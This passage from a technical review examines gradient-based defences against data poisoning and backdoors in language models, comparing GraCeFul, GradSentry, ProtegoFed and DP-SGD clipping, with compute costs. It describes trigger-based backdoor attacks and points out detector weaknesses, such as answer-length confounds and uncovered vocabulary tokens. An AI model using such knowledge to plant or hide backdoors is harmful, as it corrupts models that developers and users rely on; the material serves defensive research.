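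AGPD also flags images that were mislabelled by accident. In a test with 1,000 mislabelled images in the target class, it found every poisoned image, but the false positive rate rose to 1.8%, or roughly 800 images. Most of these were probably the mislabelled ones, since Yuan and colleagues explain that the method filters them out along with the poisoned images.

### GraCeFul: clustering the gradients

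Language models don't sort inputs into a few classes, so AGPD's search for a target class doesn't carry over. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, cluster per-example gradients instead. They consider someone who downloads a question-answering dataset and fine-tunes a language model on it. Their method, GraCeFul, runs on the pretrained model before fine-tuning:

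1. Compute each example's gradient for the output layer. This is a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every entry of the feature vector, which for Llama-2-7B means 32,000 by 4,096, or 131 million numbers.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, and keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each dimension. This leaves about 2 million numbers.
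3. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the examples differ most.
4. Split the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and delete the smaller cluster.

Wu and colleagues chose the transform because earlier work suggested that networks learn a backdoor faster than ordinary behaviour at low frequencies, but there is reason to doubt that frequency matters here. The full transform is a rotation, which preserves norms and cosine similarities, so only discarding the higher frequencies can affect the clustering. The entries of a feature vector also have no natural order, unlike the pixels of an image, so "low frequency" has no clear meaning along that dimension. Keeping a fixed 1/64 of the rotated gradient may work much like a random projection, which roughly preserves angles. Wu and colleagues tested other layers and clustering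 algorithms, but their ablations didn't include a version without the transform.

The last-layer formula gives a simpler explanation for the clusters. Each token of an answer adds a term (p − e_y)hᵀ to the gradient. In every poison, the attacker appended the same invitation to click a malicious link. A pretrained model assigns a low probability to this invitation after a short factual answer, so the invitation's tokens have large prediction errors that are similar across poisons. The poisons' gradients therefore share a large component.

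Wu and colleagues tested three attacks on four datasets with Llama-2-7B. BadNets puts four rare words in the question, AddSent adds a fixed sentence to it, and CBA places different trigger words in different parts of the prompt. Poisoned examples made up a tenth of each dataset. WebQA had 3,401 training examples, and FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ had 5,000 each.

GraCeFul found between 98.4% and 100% of the poisoned examples on the three larger datasets and between 87% and 89% on WebQA. The published figures imply that it flagged no clean examples in any of the twelve tests. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero in every test, even on WebQA, where about 40 poisoned examples stayed in the data.

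### GradSentry: scoring each example by itself

GraCeFul always splits the data into two clusters and deletes the smaller one, even if there are no poisons. This works only if the poisons are the smaller group. GradSentry avoids both problems by scoring each example separately, again from the output-layer gradient of the pretrained model. It skips the transform and keeps only the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns, which for Llama-2 covers 4,000 of the 32,000 tokens.

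They then break the remaining matrix into singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices that each have a single direction, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of these parts. The squared norm of the gradient is the sum of their squares. GradSentry takes the 16 largest and computes

p_j = σ_j / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

This normalised entropy is 0 if one direction carries the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 carry equal shares. It is 0.25 if two directions share the gradient equally, 0.5 if four do and 0.75 if eight do.

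The first formula discards the gradient's size because it divides by the sum of the singular values. A very large gradient along one direction scores 0, while a tiny one spread over 16 directions scores 1.

Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because they have to train the model on two things at once, the ordinary task and the link between trigger and output. GradSentry puts its threshold between the two peaks in the scores, or at 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks. That fallback doesn't suit every model, since the best threshold was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral but often about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia.

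### GradSentry's results

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and the same four datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Zhao and colleagues added a fourth attack, StyleBkd, whose trigger is text rewritten in the style of the Bible. GradSentry found 100% of the poisons in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero in each.

They also report F1, which combines recall with precision:

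F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GradSentry's F1 was between 70% and 73% on WebQA and above 97% on the other three datasets. Recall was 100%, so any errors were clean examples that it flagged. The numbers of missed poisons and flagged clean examples in the table follow from the published recall and F1 scores, and the ranges cover the four attacks.

| Dataset | Poisons | Clean examples | Poisons GraCeFul missed | Clean examples GradSentry flagged | Clean data GraCeFul kept when there were no poisons | Clean data GradSentry kept when there were no poisons |
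|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 340 | 3,061 | 35–39 | 246–295 | 52.46% | 89.36% |
| FreebaseQA | 500 | 4,500 | 0 | 1–2 | 95.70% | 99.94% |
| CoQA | 500 | 4,500 | 0–5 | 3–4 | 77.64% | 99.94% |
| NQ | 500 | 4,500 | 2–8 | 24–27 | 91.66% | 99.42% |

GradSentry missed no poisons, and GraCeFul again flagged no clean examples when the data contained poisons. The choice between them depends on whether a defender would rather lose clean data or keep a few poisons. Neither mistake did much harm in these tests. Both methods reduced attack success to zero, except for 0.30% in one GraCeFul run, and the fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on WebQA.

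The last two columns matter most to a defender who doesn't know whether an attack has taken place. When WebQA contained no poisoned examples, GraCeFul deleted nearly half of it and GradSentry deleted about a tenth.

GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the share of poisons from 1% to 90%. GraCeFul's F1 fell to 50% or less when poisons made up more than half the data, as expected of a method that deletes the smaller group. Precision falls when poisons are rare, even if recall doesn't. At 1%, WebQA would contain 34 poisons. If GradSentry's false positive rate stayed at about 9%, it would also flag around 300 clean examples, so only about one in ten flagged examples would be a poison.

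Zhao and colleagues also report 100% recall when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set. The detector scores the examples on the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, so its recall and F1 scores are the same in both cases, and this result isn't a second test of it.

### Does GradSentry detect backdoors or long answers?

GradSentry may have detected longer answers rather than the backdoor itself. Clean answers in the four datasets average about five tokens, and the attacker's sentence adds roughly a dozen, which makes a poisoned answer about three times as long as a clean one.

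An answer's length limits its score. Each answer token contributes one term (p − e_y)hᵀ to the gradient, and each term has a single direction, so the gradient of a five-token answer has at most five directions. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in this kind of fine-tuning, a five-token answer can't score above log 5 / log 16, or about 0.58. An answer needs more than eight tokens to score above 0.75, and a 17-token answer has no such limit. The best thresholds on FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ were all between 0.749 and 0.759, so most clean answers in these datasets would be too short to reach them.

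The similar thresholds support this explanation. CoQA's prompts are more than five times as long as FreebaseQA's, but the two datasets have almost the same threshold, which would be odd if the score depended on the prompt's tokens. The explanation may also account for WebQA's false positives. WebQA's training prompt asks for a list of all relevant answers, so a clean question with many correct answers would have a long list. But FreebaseQA uses the same prompt, so this would work only if WebQA's questions have several answers more often than FreebaseQA's.

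A direct test would use poisoned answers that are no longer than the clean ones, but the published experiments don't include one. Zhao and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, which kept the malicious sentence and more of the original answer's text, and recall stayed at 100%.

The four attacks also use different triggers in the prompt but always add the same sentence to the answer. GradSentry's F1 scores barely changed across the attacks, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the malicious sentence dominates the gradient's structure. The tests therefore show that the method works against one malicious output with four different triggers. A backdoor that changed a single word of the answer, or made the model comply with harmful requests, might produce quite different gradients.

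A check for repeated text would probably have caught these poisons without gradients, since hundreds of answers ended in the same sentence. The other defences in the comparison were GraCeFul, CUBE (which clusters the model's internal features), ONION (which removes odd words from prompts) and CleanGen (which checks the output against that of a clean model). None ranks examples by answer length, repeated phrases or gradient norm.

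The most important omission here is a ranking of examples by gradient norm. Guan and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients in ordinary instruction data mostly had very short answers. If the same is true of these datasets, the longer poisoned answers could have smaller gradients than many clean ones, and a norm threshold would remove the wrong examples. But the unexpected link could also produce errors large enough to outweigh the effect of length. Zhao and colleagues had already computed the gradients needed for the ranking, which would have settled this.

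### Which layer shows the poison

In both groups of language-model tests, the signal was strongest near the output. Zhao and colleagues computed GradSentry's score for 28 parts of Llama-2-7B. The output layer gave 100% recall and an F1 score of 99.80%. Several parts of the last transformer layer came close, with F1 scores of up to 99.50%, while the first layer was almost useless.

In the middle layers, F1 often fell to about 18%, which is what a detector would score by flagging every example when a tenth are poisons. The automatic threshold caused part of this drop. With the best possible threshold, one part of a middle layer would have reached an F1 of 95%.

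The score also worked poorly on LoRA matrices, where GradSentry's F1 was at most 27%. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to some of them. The shape of A and B probably explains much of the poor performance. In these tests, B had only four columns, so its gradient had at most four singular values and the entropy had little room to vary.

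The results differ when gradients are clustered. When Wu and colleagues ran GraCeFul on FreebaseQA, attack success was zero whether they used the gradient of the output layer or of a B matrix in the last layer. With a B matrix in the first layer, the attacks succeeded between 60% and 99% of the time. A layer can therefore work well with one gradient score and badly with another.

### When the data are split among several organisations

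In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when poisons are scattered among all the organisations, none of which is malicious. Each organisation holds only a small part of the data, which makes clustering harder. They divided each of the four datasets equally among 25 organisations, so each organisation had about 136 examples from WebQA or 200 from one of the others.

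The table compares GraCeFul's recall on Vicuna-7B in this setting with its recall on undivided data in Wu and colleagues' tests, for the three attacks that both studies used.

| Dataset | GraCeFul, undivided data | GraCeFul, 25 parts | ProtegoFed, 25 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89% | 68–83% | 92–100% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CoQA | 99.6–100% | 72–92% | 100% |
| NQ | 98–100% | 88–96% | 99–100% |

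On the divided WebQA data with BadNets poisons, about four in five of the examples GraCeFul flagged were clean. It also missed enough poisoned examples for the attack to succeed 80% of the time.

ProtegoFed lets the organisations help one another by exchanging averages instead of data:

1. Each organisation transforms and clusters the gradients of its own examples, then sends the centre of its largest cluster to a central server.
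2. The server clusters these centres, averages the largest group and sends this average back to everyone.
3. Each organisation adds the average to its own examples, clusters them again and keeps only the cluster that contains the average.

An organisation whose own data are mostly poisoned can then still identify the clean cluster. In one test with two different attackers, six in ten organisations had data that were 70% poisoned, and the exchange raised recall from 11% to 99%. Unlike GraCeFul, ProtegoFed treats all examples as clean if the clusters are poorly separated. On data without poisons, it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

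ProtegoFed uses the gradient of a 16,384-entry LoRA B matrix in the last layer. On the divided WebQA data, this matrix gave 100% recall and an F1 of 100%, while the output layer gave 76% recall and an F1 of 59%. The output layer probably did worse because 136 examples are too few to cluster well in its 131 million dimensions. The A matrix in the same layer as B gave an F1 of only 14%. LoRA sets B to zero before training, which makes the gradient for A exactly zero, so there should have been nothing to cluster.

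The method worked on nine models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with recall of at least 94.8%, though F1 fell to 68% on the smallest. These results extend the evidence to more models and a harder setting, but they aren't an independent replication, because GraCeFul, GradSentry and ProtegoFed have two authors in common and use the same four datasets and the same malicious sentence.

### Pretraining data

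Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry only on fine-tuning data and say its use in pretraining needs further investigation. Pretraining would require a much lower false positive rate. At best, GradSentry wrongly flagged 0.06% of examples, on clean FreebaseQA and CoQA data. At that rate, it would flag about 93,000 clean documents among the 155 million used for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At its WebQA rate, it would flag more than 16 million.

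The signal may also be weaker in web documents. They often have hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the gradient of a clean document can spread over many directions too. If GradSentry's high scores come partly from the contrast between five-token answers and longer ones, much of that contrast would disappear. GradSentry also needs a model that already handles the language well, so a developer who trains from scratch would have to score the documents with an older model.

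If filtering the training data isn't practical, a defender can look for triggers while the model is in use. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) tests this on text classifiers built on pretrained encoder models. In these classifiers, the trigger token in a poisoned input tended to dominate the model's attention, which determines how much each token affects the others. It also tended to dominate the gradient signal, which shows how much each token matters to the prediction. The paper's defence combines the two into an anomaly score, and it reduced attack success more than existing defences did. It can block a triggered input but doesn't identify the training examples that created the backdoor.

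## What does it cost to compute per-example gradients?

Computing the gradient norm of every example during training takes almost no extra computation, because backpropagation already produces everything needed. Using gradient direction takes more resources, because comparing examples requires storing their gradients or compressed versions of them. Detectors that compare every pair of examples can handle a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but not a large language model's pretraining data.

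### Why ordinary training never shows them

A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to give an output z = Wa. For each example, backpropagation computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, the example's gradient for W is the matrix g aᵀ. At the last layer, g is the prediction error p − e_y and a is the feature vector h, which gives the formula from the first section.

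A training step needs only the sum of these matrices over the batch. Training software therefore stacks the inputs of all m examples into one matrix A and their output gradients into another matrix G, with one row per example, and multiplies the two:

GᵀA = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_m a_mᵀ

The matrix multiplication sums the per-example gradients as it runs, so they are never stored separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the summed gradient contains 16.8 million numbers, while separate gradients for 100 examples would contain 1.68 billion.

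### The naive way

The obvious method is to run backpropagation on one example at a time. Goodfellow counts as many operations for this as for ordinary backpropagation, so doing both should only double the work. In practice this method is far slower, because GPUs are fast only when they process many examples in one large multiplication. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) cites a straightforward implementation that made training 1,000 times slower, even on a small network.

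Storage is a bigger obstacle. One full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at two bytes per number. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples would need 70 TB, and a billion documents would need 14 million TB.

Most work on the cost of computing per-example gradients comes from privacy research. DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent, clips each example's gradient and adds noise so that no single example can affect the model much. Clipping requires the norm of every example's gradient at every step. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, holds the per-example gradients of a whole batch in memory. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Opacus could not fit even one example at a time on a 24 GB GPU with GPT-2-large, a model of about 800 million parameters.

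### The norm without the gradient

Goodfellow's method avoids building the matrix g aᵀ. Its squared norm splits into a product, as it did at the last layer:

‖g aᵀ‖² = Σ_k Σ_j g_k² a_j² = (Σ_k g_k²) × (Σ_j a_j²) = ‖g‖² × ‖a‖²

Suppose a = (3, 4) and g = (1, 2, 2). The gradient matrix has the rows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (6, 8), and its squared entries add up to 9 + 16 + 36 + 64 + 36 + 64 = 225. Multiplying the squared norms of a and g also gives 25 × 9 = 225, so the norm is 15 either way. The norm for the whole network is the square root of the sum of the layers' squared norms. If a second layer had a squared norm of 64, the network's norm would be √(225 + 64) = 17.

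Backpropagation already holds both vectors in memory. If every layer has width p, the extra work per example and layer grows with p, while the work of ordinary backpropagation grows with p². For a layer of width 4,096, the extra work is about 1/4,096 of the ordinary work, ignoring constant factors.

The formula assumes that each example's loss depends on that example alone. Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, breaks this assumption because it rescales each example's activations using the average over the batch.

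### Texts have one term per token

A language model applies each linear layer to every token, so the gradient of a text with T tokens is a sum of T matrices, g₁a₁ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ. These can reinforce or cancel one another, so the lengths of the vectors no longer determine the norm. Li, Tramèr and colleagues extended Goodfellow's result to this case. The squared norm of a sum is the sum of the inner products of every pair of terms, and each inner product splits into two factors:

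‖Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ‖² = Σ_t Σ_s (a_t · a_s) × (g_t · g_s)

The calculation needs two T × T matrices, one containing the products of the inputs and the other the products of the output gradients.

Suppose two tokens have inputs a₁ = (1, 2) and a₂ = (2, 1) and gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (1, 1). The inner products of the inputs are 5, 4, 4 and 5, and those of the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 5 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 23. The full gradient has rows (3, 3) and (2, 1), whose squared entries also add up to 23. The two tokens' own squared norms are 5 and 10, and the remaining 8 arises because their contributions to the gradient point in similar directions.

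Li, Tramèr and colleagues call their method ghost clipping because it never computes the per-example gradients themselves. It saves the most memory in layers with many parameters. GPT-2's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, has about 38 million parameters, and its gradients for ten examples take about 1.5 GB. The two matrices for one example hold about 2 million numbers at GPT-2's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, and far fewer for texts of a few hundred tokens. In tests on GPT-2 models, ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus and only slightly more than ordinary training.

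### Choosing the cheaper route for each layer

The two matrices grow with the square of the text's length, so for a long enough text it takes less memory to build the gradient. Bu, Mao and Xu choose between the two for each layer. If p is the number of outputs and D the number of inputs, their method uses the two matrices when

2T² < p × D

and builds the per-example gradient otherwise. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the switch comes at about 2,900 tokens. For Llama-2-7B's output layer, with its 32,000 outputs, it comes at about 8,100.

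The choice matters most in image networks, where T is the number of positions in a layer's output grid. The table shows how many numbers each route must store per image in VGG-11, an 11-layer classifier, for 224-by-224-pixel images.

| Layer | Positions | Two matrices | Building the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 50,176 | 5.0 billion | 1,700 |
| Sixth convolutional layer | 784 | 1.2 million | 2.3 million |
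| First fully connected layer | 1 | 2 | 100 million |
| All 11 layers | | 5.3 billion | 133 million |

Taking the cheaper route in each layer brings the total down to 3.4 million.

Bu, Mao and Xu timed the methods on ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, with batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images and a 16 GB GPU.

| Method | Time per epoch | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14 s | 3.30 GB |
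| Mixed method | 37 s | 3.31 GB |
| Two matrices in every layer | 59 s | 4.00 GB |
| Building gradients one layer at a time | 45 s | 6.32 GB |
| Opacus | Out of memory | More than 16 GB |

The mixed method used hardly any extra memory but took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training. The paper's headline figure of less than twice as long doesn't hold for this model at this batch size. Much of the extra time is spent on a second backward pass, which the method needs for clipping. After computing the norms, it multiplies each example's loss by its clipping factor and runs backpropagation again. A defender who wants only the norms can skip that pass.

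Even clipping doesn't need two full backward passes. Goodfellow had already suggested rescaling each example's row of G and repeating only the final multiplication, GᵀA. *Zero Redundancy Distributed Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called book-keeping that also needs only one full backward pass. It took 8% more time and 5% more memory than ordinary training on a 300-million-parameter image model, and 3% more time and 1% more memory on GPT-2-large. Earlier systems that spread private training over several GPUs were two to nine times slower than ordinary training. Bu, Liu and colleagues made the method work on models too large for one GPU and used it to train a 100-billion-parameter model.

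For long texts, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, instead build each example's gradient during the backward pass, measure its norm, and only then add it to the others. The extra arithmetic is the same share of the training step at any text length, but the GPU has to move more data in and out of memory. They estimate that this method moves about as much data as ghost clipping for a 10-billion-parameter model and texts of 4,096 tokens, and that ghost clipping moves less for larger models and shorter texts.

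### Per-example norms through a whole pretraining run

Google has already computed per-example gradients throughout the pretraining of a language model. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with DP-SGD, which computes and clips a separate gradient for each training example. They used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip processed four examples at once, and the run combined 64 such rounds into one update, for an expected batch of about 518,000 examples. Over 100,000 updates, that comes to about 52 billion per-example gradients, or about four passes through the 13-trillion-token dataset.

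They also cut examples to 1,024 tokens, which reduced the computation and allowed the very large batches that private training needs. Each example is therefore a window that may hold several documents or only part of one, and a defender who logged the norms from this run would have one number per window. If a short poisoned document shared its window with clean text, its effect on the norm would depend on that text.

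VaultGemma was a privacy project, and the paper reports no search for poisoned data. But it shows that the computing power required doesn't by itself rule out norm-based screening of pretraining data, at least for a small model.

### What each detector has to keep

Per-example gradient norms take little compute, but this helps only the detectors that use nothing else. The table lists what the detectors and scores from earlier sections need.

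| Method | What it computes | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Norm threshold, GraNd, self-influence | The norm of each gradient | One number per example |
| GradSentry | The spread of one output-layer gradient at a time | One number per example |
| GAS | Cosine similarity with an attacked input's gradient, at each checkpoint | The attacked input's gradient and one running total per example |
| EPIC | Distances between examples of the same class | One short vector per example |
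| Sever | The direction in which the gradients vary most | All the gradients, or one direction and many passes over the data |
| GraCeFul | Similarity between all pairs of examples | A compressed gradient per example and the table of pairs |

GAS uses gradient direction, but it compares each training example's gradient with a single known gradient, so it can avoid storing the training gradients. If M is the attacked input's gradient for a layer, its dot product with a training example's gradient g aᵀ equals g · (M a). The defender multiplies the layer's input a by M and takes the dot product with g, which requires little compute compared with a training step. The compute adds up when the defender repeats the pass at every checkpoint and has many suspicious inputs to check.

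Sever has to find the direction v, so it has no known gradient to compare with. A defender without enough memory to store every example's gradient can start with a random direction, compute each example's projection onto it, add up the centred gradients weighted by these projections, and repeat with the result. This procedure, called power iteration, needs memory for only a few vectors as long as the parameter list. But each repetition takes another pass over all the data, and Sever repeats the whole process after retraining the model.

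For detectors that compare examples with one another, the more compact way to store a gradient again depends on the length of the text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe two exact forms in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. The materialised form is the full matrix, while the factorised form keeps only the vectors a_t and g_t for each token. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the factorised form is smaller for texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

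Comparing two factorised gradients requires pairing every token of one text with every token of the other. With 20 tokens each, this takes about 3.3 million operations, against 16.8 million for the full matrices. With 1,000 tokens each, it takes about 8 billion. Short question-and-answer data and web documents therefore need different methods, so dattri-LLM estimates the computation both methods require for each layer and operation and uses the one that requires less.

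### How long the detectors take

Zhao and colleagues compare how the computing requirements of GradSentry and GraCeFul grow. In the table, N is the number of examples, C is the compute needed for one example's forward and backward pass, G is the number of gradient entries kept per example, k is the number of singular values (16), and r is the number of dimensions after compression (32 in GraCeFul).

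| Method | Time grows with | Extra memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | N × (C + G × k) | N |
| GraCeFul | N × C + N × G × r + N² × r | N × G + N² |

The N² terms come from comparing all pairs. A set of 5,000 examples has 12.5 million pairs, few enough to compare easily. The 155 million documents used for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments would have about 12 quadrillion. At a billion comparisons per second, comparing them all would take about 139 days. The compressed gradients, with about 2 million numbers each, would fill more than 600 TB at two bytes per number.

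Zhao and colleagues also measured running times on Llama-2-7B. The ranges cover four attacks, and the last column gives CUBE's times for comparison.

| Dataset | Examples | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,401 | 99–113 s | 194–210 s | 249–277 s |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 145–167 s | 262–379 s | 369–402 s |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 174–209 s | 306–584 s | 634–964 s |
| NQ | 5,000 | 147–161 s | 276–402 s | 483–679 s |

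GradSentry took 29 to 42 milliseconds per example in these runs, within the general range of 20 to 50 that Zhao and colleagues give. GraCeFul's times on CoQA differ by almost a factor of two between attacks with the same number of examples, so small differences in the table mean little. All three methods take minutes on a fine-tuning set of this size.

At 30 milliseconds per document, one pass over a billion documents would take about 347 GPU-days, or a little over eight hours on 1,000 GPUs. The real figure would probably be higher, because documents in a web corpus are often much longer than the questions and answers in these tests. But Zhao and colleagues' formula counts a full backward pass, and GradSentry needs only the gradient of the output layer, which backpropagation reaches first and can stop at. In Bu, Mao and Xu's operation counts, a forward pass is about a third of the work of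 a training step, so screening with a model of the same size should take well under half the compute of one training pass.

### Storing compressed gradients

A defender who wants to ask new questions later, such as which examples resemble a newly discovered attack, needs to store something for every example. Researchers face the same problem in training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. They usually use random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter vector. This approximately preserves norms and cosine similarities.

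For a linear layer, the software can shrink a and g separately before combining them, without ever forming the full gradient. Liu and colleagues shrink each to 64 dimensions, which leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per layer. Llama-2-7B has 224 linear layers besides its output layer, so one example would take about 1.8 MB instead of 14 GB, and 5,000 examples about 9 GB instead of 70 TB. Liu and colleagues used this compression to run three attribution methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four GPUs. They tested only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, which shows that the model fits on those GPUs but not that processing a whole corpus would be practical.

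Loading stored gradients can take longer than the arithmetic. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *LoRIF* that an existing method took 211 seconds on 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, with 96% of that time spent loading gradients. Their own method approximates each projected gradient matrix by the product of two vectors, so a 64-by-64 matrix needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096. This cut the time to 11 seconds, and a similar approximation in a later step cut it to 7. They also indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model.

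Compressing the gradients makes the scores less accurate. Li, Le and colleagues found that as the projection got smaller, the scores became noticeably worse at predicting what happened when they retrained models on parts of the data. Better compression can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a method that stores projected gradients at very low precision. It did better with 96 KB per example than its competitors did with 1,536 KB. The uncompressed gradients took 162 MB each.

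Finding rare poisons from compressed gradients is harder than the general attribution these tests measure. Projecting gradients onto k random dimensions adds a random error of about 1/√k to the cosine similarity of two unrelated gradients, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Among a billion clean examples, the largest error would be about six times that, or 0.09. A poison whose gradient has a true similarity of 0.09 with the attacked input's would be indistinguishable from the highest-scoring clean examples, but one with a similarity of 0.5 would still stand out.

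The compression method also has to suit the detector. Li, Le and colleagues' two-vector approximation keeps only one direction from each matrix, while GradSentry's score measures how evenly a gradient spreads over 16 directions. So every example compressed this way would score 0, poisoned or not.

### Cheaper stand-ins and what they lose

The last-layer gradient takes the least compute of any substitute for the full per-example gradient, since it needs only a forward pass. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signal of backdoors in language models in this layer, so using it alone may lose little in that setting. It is riskier for image models, where Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first layer dominated the gradient in some attacks and the last layer in others.

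GradSentry goes further and covers only the first 4,000 tokens of Llama-2's vocabulary. If an answer contains any other token, that token's row, which holds the largest part of the error, is missing, leaving only the probabilities the model gave to other tokens. This was enough to detect the attacker's sentence in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but an attacker could deliberately choose words outside the covered tokens.

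Gray and colleagues tried a different subset, the normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size and have very few parameters. Their GPU routine computes per-example norms for these layers during the backward pass without slowing training. In a language model with 111 million parameters, the normalisation layers predicted the whole network's gradient noise scale well. This scale measures how much individual gradients vary relative to the size of their average, and developers use it to choose batch sizes.

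This statistic describes a whole batch, but a poison detector needs to rank individual examples. Two layers can give similar estimates of a batch's noise even when different examples have the largest gradient in each layer. Gray and colleagues had no reason to check for this, and their paper reports no test on poisoned data, so the shortcut is untested for poison detection.

The compute needed for influence estimates such as TracIn and GAS is proportional to the number of checkpoints, so using fewer checkpoints is another way to reduce it. Ten checkpoints over a billion documents would take about 3,470 GPU-days at the rate above. However, the early checkpoints matter most for norm-based scores, and developers may have deleted them to save storage.

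A defender can avoid checkpoints by logging scores during training. Liu and colleagues' library captures per-example gradients from an unmodified training loop and can remove an example's contribution before the model updates. They used this to drop the half of each batch that was least useful for a chosen task while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model. The same mechanism could drop examples with unusual gradients, although they did not try it. Such a filter scores each batch only once, at whatever stage training has reached, and has to drop examples immediately, without the distribution of scores over the whole dataset that GradSentry uses to set its threshold.

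## Does clipping large gradients work as well as removing the examples?

Clipping works well against a few poisons but poorly against many. It limits how far any single example can move the model, so the defender doesn't have to identify the poisons, but an attacker can compensate by adding more of them. Removal can stop an attack of any size if a detector finds enough of the poisons. Researchers have rarely tested both on the same attack, so most of the evidence for comparing them comes from separate experiments.

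### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD, the private training method from the previous section, is the usual way to clip per-example gradients. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) sets out one training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch.
2. Shorten any gradient whose norm exceeds the limit C to length C, without changing its direction: clip(g) = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖).
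3. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation C × σ to every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

In a batch of 100, a poisoned example with a gradient norm of 10 contributes a vector of length 10 / 100 = 0.1 to the average gradient. Clipping its gradient to a norm of 1 reduces that to 0.01. Ten poisoned examples whose clipped gradients point the same way together contribute 0.1 again. Ten aligned examples with norms of 1 before clipping would also contribute 0.1, and clipping would not affect them.

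Many developers already clip gradients to keep training stable. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) notes that clipping after averaging is usually enough for this. But clipping after averaging doesn't protect against poisons, because it shrinks every example's contribution by the same factor and leaves the poison's share unchanged.

The clipping limit, C, is hard to choose. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) explains that a very small C distorts the gradients and slows learning, while a large C clips little and requires more noise for the same privacy.

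The noise hides the effect of a few poisons. Suppose there are 10,000 examples in batches of 100, with C = 1 and σ = 1. The noise in the attacker's direction then has a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, the same size as the push from one clipped poison. But the noise is added at all 100 steps of an epoch, while the poison appears in only one. The standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after one epoch it is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the poison. After 50 epochs, the noise is about 0.71 and the poison at most 0.5. Ten aligned poisons would reach 5, which is too large for the noise to hide.

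### One poison at a time

Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD as a defence in 2020, on small models and mostly with too little noise for meaningful privacy. In their targeted attacks, the attacker added one clean-label poison before the defender re-trained a model for 50 epochs. They counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the target at any epoch, which is a strict test for the defence.

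The table below shows the results with clipping and no noise. The last column is the relative accuracy drop, the share of its accuracy that the model lost.

| Data and model | Limit | Success, undefended | Success, clipped | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, linear | 0.1 | 46.58% | 9.33% | Under 0.1 |
| FashionMNIST, two-layer network | 1.0 | Not given | 1.33% | 0.04 |
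| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.1 | 50.00% | 21.00% | 0.48 |

The CIFAR-10 model lost nearly half its accuracy, so few developers would accept this defence. A run with a noise multiplier of 0.4 had almost the same attack success, 21.21%, but its accuracy dropped by only 0.15. Noise normally lowers accuracy, so this run probably used a larger clipping limit.

Some of the protection did not come from clipping the poison. Hong and colleagues also used DP-SGD at only one stage, with a clipping limit of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01 on the linear Purchase-100 model.

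| Stage that used DP-SGD | One-shot attack success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 46.58% |
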